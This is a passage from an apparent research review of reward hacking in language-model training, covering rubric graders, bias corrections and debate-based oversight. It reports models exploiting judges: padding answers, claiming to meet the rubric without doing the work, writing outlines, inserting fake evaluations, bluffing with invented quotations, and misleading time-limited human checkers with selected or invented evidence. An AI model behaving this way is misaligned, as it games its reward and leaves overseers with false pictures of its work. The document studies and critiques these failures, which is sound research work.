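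TruthfulQA's questions have known answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge's taste. CIRM changed the trained models' scores on it by between −0.3 and +1.0 points. It therefore seems to do little harm, but the evidence that it makes models more truthful is weak. DPO is also a fairly mild test of CIRM, because the model learns from one fixed set of ranked answers and can't keep writing new ones to find weaknesses in the reward.

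### Exploitation of other features

The same study offers slight evidence that correcting a reward model for one presentation feature can lead the trained model to exploit another. Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma with the 2-billion-parameter reward model, then counted presentation features in its answers to MT-Bench questions. One of the corrections, locally weighted regression, estimates the part of the reward that depends on length and subtracts it.

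| Reward used in training | Average length | Exclamation marks per answer | Bold markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,323 | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Original | 1,538 | 0.50 | 21.2 |
| Length penalty | 1,194 | 0.66 | 18.3 |
| Locally weighted regression | 1,446 | 0.62 | 20.0 |
| CIRM | 1,511 | 0.49 | 20.1 |

Both length corrections made answers shorter than the original reward did, but exclamation marks became more common. CIRM, which also targets exclamation marks, avoided the increase but shortened answers by less than 2%.

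The pattern fits the earlier calculation, but its cause is uncertain. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a few answers with many exclamation marks could produce a difference of this size. The length penalty also reduced the share of training pairs in which the preferred answer had more exclamation marks, from 67.6% to 59.0%, so the increase didn't simply come from a stronger preference in the training data. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, neither length correction increased exclamation marks, and both reduced bold text.

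## Training models against rubric graders

Developers also train models against rubrics, using a judge's verdicts on the criteria as the reward. This lets them train on open-ended questions in fields such as medicine and science, where there is often no answer key. Several studies from 2026 found that the models still learn to earn credit they don't deserve, sometimes through presentation and sometimes through content that only roughly matches the criteria.

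### From criteria to a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each training question has its own weighted criteria. Positive weights go to things an answer should contain, and negative weights to things it should avoid. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict $g_k$ on each criterion, with 1 meaning that the criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

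$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. For the question about water boiling on a mountain, a rubric might have three criteria:

- The answer explains that lower air pressure lowers the boiling point (+3).
- It gives a correct boiling temperature for a stated altitude (+5).
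- It contains a false statement (−2).

A correct answer that gives the figure of 93°C at 2,000 meters earns (3 + 5 + 2)/10 = 1.0. A correct answer without a figure earns 0.5. An answer that gives 83°C earns 0.3, or 1.0 if the judge misses the error.

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. With rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, the results are about 1.36, −0.34 and −1.02. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

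Suppose a lenient judge accepts "noticeably lower at 2,000 meters" as a boiling temperature. The vague answer's reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the same as for the answer with the figure. The vague answer is also safer, because a model that gives no number can't get it wrong. Training would then favor vagueness, even though the rubric has no criteria for style and the answer contains no padding, formatting or confident phrasing.

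### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of this undeserved credit a model gains during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. They ran the training twice on each set, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

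Their main measure, the exploitation rate, looks only at credit that the model has just gained. Let $c$ run over the criteria of all the test questions, and let $w_c$ be the weight of criterion $c$. Set $n_c = 1$ if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and $n_c = 0$ otherwise. Set $r_c = 1$ if all three panel judges reject it, and $r_c = 0$ otherwise. Then

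$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, n_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c\, n_c}$$

If the model gains credit for criteria worth 40 points and the panel rejects criteria worth 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

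With Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the weak judge's medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

Much of the starting rate is probably ordinary grading error. By the panel's count, the untrained model met about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. At those rates, it would credit roughly 28 of every 100 criteria, and about 10 of those credits, more than a third, would be wrong. The increase during training is more informative than the starting level, but because the rate is a share, it also rises when real improvements run out and the number of wrong credits stays the same.

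In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's score kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's figure of a quarter doesn't match its listed scores). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training with the weak judge still improved on the original model, but the steps after 200, more than half of the run, brought no further benefit.

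Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three groups:

| Error | Share | Example for the boiling-water rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a temperature and an altitude, and the answer gives only the altitude |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The answer mentions thin air, and the judge infers the link to boiling |
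| Credit for something related | 29.4% | The answer discusses cooking times at altitude, not boiling points |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions barely changed during training.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the study also tests a way to decide when to stop training without them. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the model learns what good answers contain. In all four runs it tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's own score could not show when to stop, because it was still near its maximum when training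 ended.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A better judge fixes only part of the problem, because a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge, on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. (The published counts, which leave out ties, give 86% and 82%.) The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

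| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happens because the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention but can't list every false or irrelevant thing an answer might say.

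This rewards length. Suppose a model could add one more claim, which has a 20% chance of matching a criterion worth 5 points and a 40% chance of being false. If a false statement deducts 2 points, the claim gains 1.0 points on average and loses 0.8. Adding it raises the expected score, although it is twice as likely to be false as to be useful. Because "contains a false statement" is a yes-or-no criterion, the penalty also applies only once, so errors after the first don't lower the score further.

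The trained model behaved roughly as this predicts. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet by ending every answer with the same sentence.

Length may also explain most of the fall in factual correctness. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.008). The panel rated correctness by the number of errors, with the lowest score for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. That rating is defensible because a patient who reads the whole answer encounters more errors, but it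 doesn't mean that each claim became more likely to be false.

The prompt used for the comparison without rubrics may also have favored the original model. It asked the panel to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench questions, where about 76% of the rubric weight is for presence, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel preferred the original in 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. I think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that a large gain in rubric score can come with no gain, and probably some loss, in overall quality.

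### One known bias at a time

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows an answer's true quality or which of a judge's many biases the model has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's quality, $B$ is the combined effect of all the biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Hacking means that $B$ grows during training while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. Since only $J$ is visible, they built a setup called CHERRL that adds a bias of known size. One judge scores the answer against the rubric as usual. A second judge checks for a single feature, and the answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if it has it. The model trains on the sum, and the researchers track the two parts separately.

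They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features: particular words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They tested each one on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

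The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus had opened a gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. This date depended strongly on how the feature was related to good answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, so a value below 1 means that poor answers were more likely to have the feature.

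| Feature and dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Good wishes, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Training increases the frequency of whatever good answers contain, so a feature that already accompanies them becomes more common early on. This pattern comes from only six runs, but if it holds, a model may learn to exploit a judge's bias toward features such as lists and technical vocabulary early in training, because these often accompany good answers. At that stage its answers are still improving and nobody is checking for problems.

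The damage did not always show up on other tests. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model that learned to add good wishes reached only 43.2 on HealthBench, but on Arena-Hard, where another judge compares answers, it scored 10.7, about the same as the 10.6 scored by the model trained without a bonus.

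Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses the shortcut, measures how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began. Across the six runs, its estimates of the starting step were off by 120 steps in total, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents. Simpler monitors that examined each checkpoint separately missed three of the six cases, because a single answer that ends with good wishes looks harmless. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The added biases were also large and simple, and a real preference for fluent prose would be harder to find.

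### Presentation or loose matching

The features in CHERRL all concern presentation, while the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified are mostly failures to check content, so a remedy for the first may not fix the second. A content-only rubric, which can help with fixed answers, removes the points for style. But in the medical rubrics, style criteria carried only 11.3% of the weight, while criteria about the presence of facts carried 70.6%. A developer could delete every style criterion and still have a judge that accepts an answer meeting only half of a two-part requirement. Stripping the formatting wouldn't help either, since it doesn't change whether an answer is on topic.

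Loose matching between answers and criteria can be fixed with a more accurate judge or more specific criteria. For example, "says that water boils at about 93°C at 2,000 meters" is harder to satisfy by accident than "discusses the effect of altitude". But even perfect matching doesn't check claims that the rubric doesn't cover.

Some exploits combine presentation and loose matching. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then continued with rubric-based training on science questions. The model increasingly described its answers as complete instead of completing them. Asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the argument was factual, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks, but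 gave 0.648 to another model's answer that contained actual formulas. The self-praise is presentation, but it worked because the judge accepted the claim that the derivation was present without requiring the derivation itself.

### Requiring a quotation for each credit

One response is to make the judge quote its evidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues took 4,096 answers from late in training and used keywords to flag 3,082 that contained claims of being correct or meeting the rubric. The same judge then regraded these answers, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the passage that satisfies each content criterion. A final check removed credit when the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for an answer.

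| Grading | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The score fell to half its original value, even though the judge was the same model. This doesn't show that the quotations caused the drop, because the same prompt also included the warning about unsupported claims. Checking the quotations lowered the score by only another 0.018.

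In a second run, the model learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and scored 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

These regradings took place after training, so they show that the method catches exploits the model has already learned. Nobody in the study trained a model with the quotation rule in its reward. A model trained that way might learn to write one quotable sentence per criterion. The rule should help most when a judge infers something the response doesn't state, because the judge then has nothing to quote. It helps less with a two-part criterion unless the judge has to quote text for each part, and it doesn't help with errors, because a judge can easily quote a wrong figure such as "about 83°C at 2,000 meters".

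What a model learns before rubric-based training also affects how often it uses the flagged phrases. When the larger model guided the student's own answers word by word, instead of providing finished answers to copy, only 1.7% of the student's answers late in training contained those phrases, and regrading lowered its mean score from 0.894 to 0.889. Copying finished answers may have taught the first model to talk about the rubric.

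### Repairing the rubric before training

Another remedy is to find gaps in the rubric before a model can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model attacks a rubric and another repairs it. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

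In each round, an attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second judge, working without the rubric, confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the criteria. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

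Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, including RM-Bench. Rubrics written in one attempt identified the better answer with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of actually writing the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew during the process (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one test), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

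They then trained three models on 2,000 questions with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor was ahead after correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%). Yang, Zhang and colleagues fairly call this indirect evidence against hacking, because they compared finished models and did not track a more trusted score during training. A model could still have found gaps that the attacker missed, since the attacker looks for a few defects per question, whereas a model in training writes many answers to each question and learns from those that score well.

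### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target, which makes a shortcut worth learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. With $m_k = 1$ for the criteria that stay and $s_k$ for the judge's verdicts, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

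All answers to the same question face the same selection of criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. On average, the selection doesn't change which answers the training favors, apart from a scaling factor. It does add noise, most of all for an answer whose advantage depends on a single criterion. A model that has learned one trick therefore gets an unreliable reward for it, while an answer better in many respects scores well under almost any selection. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the cause.

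GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference score on questions and rubrics that the Qwen3 models had not seen in training. The table gives the reference score in percent. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Peak without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average, 30% dropped | Late average, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
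| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, the model without dropout was better at its peak than the models with dropout were later on. Stopping early would therefore have worked better than training longer with dropout, if the developer could recognize the peak. Dropout is most useful when the developer has no trusted score for deciding when to stop.

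The gains in medicine are also uncertain, because most settings had only one training run. The exception is the 4B medical model with 50% dropout. Its first run averaged 26.2, three points above the model without dropout, but its second averaged 23.1, which is no improvement. The gains of six to seven points for the 8B model in science are easier to believe.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward numbered steps, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a whole, which removes the requirement about half the time. It improved the late averages by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the figure for the 4B medical model depends on which of the two runs is used for comparison.

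Criterion dropout can't help with a defect that no criterion covers, such as a claim that Paris is in Asia. It also can't remove a bias that affects the verdict on every criterion. If a judge is more lenient whenever an answer sounds confident, a confident tone raises the score whichever criteria are selected.

### Can a panel of judges stand in for the truth?

Nearly all of this evidence relies on stronger models for the reference score. Yang, Guo and colleagues defend that choice with an argument about the shape of the curves. Without dropout, the 8B model's medical score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the reference score peaked near step 240 and then fell. Suppose the reference judge has a fixed bias $c$, so that its score at step $t$ is $Q(t) + c$, where $Q$ is true quality. The change between two steps is then

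$$[Q(t_2) + c] - [Q(t_1) + c] = Q(t_2) - Q(t_1)$$

A fixed bias shifts a whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A falling reference score therefore means that quality is falling.

The argument fails when the bias depends on the answers. If the reference judge adds $b$ points per unit of some feature $s$, the change in its score is $\Delta Q + b\,\Delta s$. Suppose true quality rises by 2 points, answers grow by 3,700 characters, and the judge deducts one point per thousand characters. The reference score then falls by 1.7 points. A bias toward or against presentation always has this form because training changes the presentation, so the argument rules out only the kind of bias that matters least here.

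Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and look for other evidence. Late in training without dropout, the 8B model's science answers all ran to the maximum length and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout best protected the scores for comparisons, limitations and other demanding content. Both observations suggest a real decline in quality rather than a quirk of the reference judge.

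A bias that both judges share is harder to notice. If both favor the same feature, their scores rise together as the model learns to exploit it, and no gap appears. A gap is good evidence that something is wrong with at least one judge, but agreement between them is little evidence that either is right.

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly rejects 10% of criteria and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same criterion 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the rate stays at 10%. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. But the members scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 against verdicts from medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and failures equally. Human graders agree with each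 other about as much, so some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among experts.

On the same measure, the strong training judge scored 80, as high as the panel members, while the weak one scored 75 to 76. The experts' verdicts therefore support ranking the strong judge above the weak one. They give less reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when the two disagree, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 models, which had not trained against these rubrics, whereas an error shared by all the judges would matter most on answers from late in training, after a model has had hundreds of steps to learn to exploit it.

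## Weaker judges overseeing stronger and more persuasive models

In the rubric experiments, researchers used stronger models to check the training judge. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger judge, and must rely on people or older models that may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Most research on this problem gives the judge advisers, strong models that argue about the answer. The judge then has to evaluate their arguments too, which can also be persuasive without being right.

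### One adviser or two

In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe the adviser. Researchers usually assign the adviser the right answer half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and respond to each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

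A simple calculation shows why persuasive presentation matters most when the judge can't check the answer. Suppose that a judge can check the arguments with probability $c$ and is then always right. Otherwise, the judge goes by whatever sounds most convincing. In a debate, let $p$ be the probability that the adviser with the right answer sounds more convincing. Then

$$\text{accuracy in debate} = c + (1-c)\,p$$

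Raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 improves accuracy by 2 points if the judge can check 90% of the arguments, but by 18 points if the judge can check only 10%. Debate therefore depends on the truth being easier to argue for, which puts $p$ above one half. If the same model argues both sides, its general skill with words should help both sides about equally.

In consultancy, let $b$ be the probability that a judge who can't check the argument believes the adviser. If the adviser is right half of the time,

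$$\text{accuracy in consultancy} = c + (1-c)\left[\tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)\right] = c + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

A more convincing adviser makes the judge more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy cancel out, so average accuracy falls only if persuasion also makes the judge less likely to check.

### Early results on persuasion

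*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on reading-comprehension questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges answering alone were 48% accurate, and human judges 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate, as they should if persuasion helps the truthful side more.

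Consultancy showed the opposite trend. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a researcher on a follow-up project attributed part of this to the model judge, which sided with the lone adviser about 90% of the time. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) calibrated the judge and trained the advisers instead of only selecting their best arguments. They found that judge accuracy rose as the debaters trained, but found no such improvement with consultancy.

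Training a single model to win human approval can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where people checked a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems under time limits, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the training, people's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read, so presentation can also mislead a judge by hiding errors.

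### Human judges with untrained advisers

Later studies tested advisers that had no special training in persuasion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held skeptical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points for skeptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

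The small change under consultancy is the net result of two large effects, as the calculation above would predict. The published counts imply that judges gave the right final answer in 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth, but in only 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. In debate, someone always argues for the truth, which may explain much of debate's advantage, whether or not the arguments themselves were less misleading.

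Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate (p = 0.028), but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement with debate is promising, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and if so, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group.

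Results for model judges were mixed, so the paper's title is too strong. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068) and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models could already answer 85–93% of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's.

In other tests, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a true or false belief about the general topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may simply be following its instructions.

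### Judges that check and judges that summarize

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, where the judge can see everything it needs. In consultancy, a strong model solved the problem and argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model served as a critic and could agree or disagree. The researchers measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. They also reviewed how often judges that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

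| Advisers → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge worked through the problem, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
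| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mostly by getting the judge to reject wrong solutions. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing was 7.3 points. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's view. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's testing were both lacking in the same two pairings, the study can't show which matters more.

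A judge that summarizes arguments without testing them seems likely to be swayed by confident prose, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that. They found that the first critique provided nearly all the benefit. When they removed the later rounds of argument, 94–99% of the verdicts in the first three pairings stayed the same. A developer could therefore drop those rounds, which give the advisers more room to be persuasive, and lose little of the benefit.

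### Advisers that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to remove the incentive to persuade. They chose difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In each of up to five turns, each model listed the points on which they disagreed, said who had the stronger argument on each, and kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model then gave the final verdict. The verdicts were correct 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate, which is about chance.

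If the judge always accepts an answer that both advisers agree on, its accuracy is roughly

$$P(\text{both advisers end up right}) + q\,P(\text{they still disagree})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. The advisers reached agreement in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of them. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the advisers. The stronger adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge that always trusted that one would have done slightly better. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't.

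They also tested the effect of persuasiveness by having one adviser write one, two or four messages per turn and the other adviser pick the message it found most persuasive.

| Messages to choose from | Accuracy, GPT-4o more persuasive | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 66.7% |

The largest difference is five questions out of 126, which could easily be chance. This doesn't contradict Khan and colleagues' result, because the selected messages had to persuade the other adviser, and the judge nearly always accepted what the two advisers agreed on. The study has no matching test for debate.

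### Training against a weaker judge

The most informative test so far trains the advisers and checks the results against known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on whether a solution's final answer was right, and the reward $r$ was the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution before the vote and received $1-r$. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

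Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments written to look like someone else's evaluation of its solution. By 30% of the way through training, these fake evaluations appeared in about 90% of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the same kind of failure affects models that train on their own verdicts without a reference answer.

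With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without one, it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Part of the stability may reflect slower learning, though, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions. Slower learning is a less natural explanation for the higher peak.

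Debate worked this well only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words the critic began to use bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also note that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

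The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded with bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Adding a rebuttal from the solver brought the weaker judge's accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved after a single critique. A rebuttal may be more useful during training than it was in Elasky and colleagues' tests of untrained advisers, because a trained critic has learned to bluff.

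A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues had a less favorable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training on easier math problems made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the easier problems explain part of the difference, since the untrained model could already solve and judge most of them.

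### Few controls on presentation

The recent studies differ in how much they controlled the advisers' presentation, and only one of them trained anyone against the judge.

| Study | Presentation of the arguments | Training against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Free, though the researchers screened the claims themselves for stylistic giveaways | No |
| Carro and colleagues | At most 100 words per turn, with the same model on both sides | No |
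| Elasky and colleagues | Free | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | At most 150 words per argument in debate; lists of four to six steps in disagreement resolution | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Free for solutions; at most 50 to 150 words for critiques and rebuttals | Yes |

None of these studies had a neutral writer rephrase both sides' arguments before the judge read them, and none ran a rewriting test, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures how much of a judge's success or failure came from presentation. A word limit controls only length, and the 150-word critiques still contained bold text.

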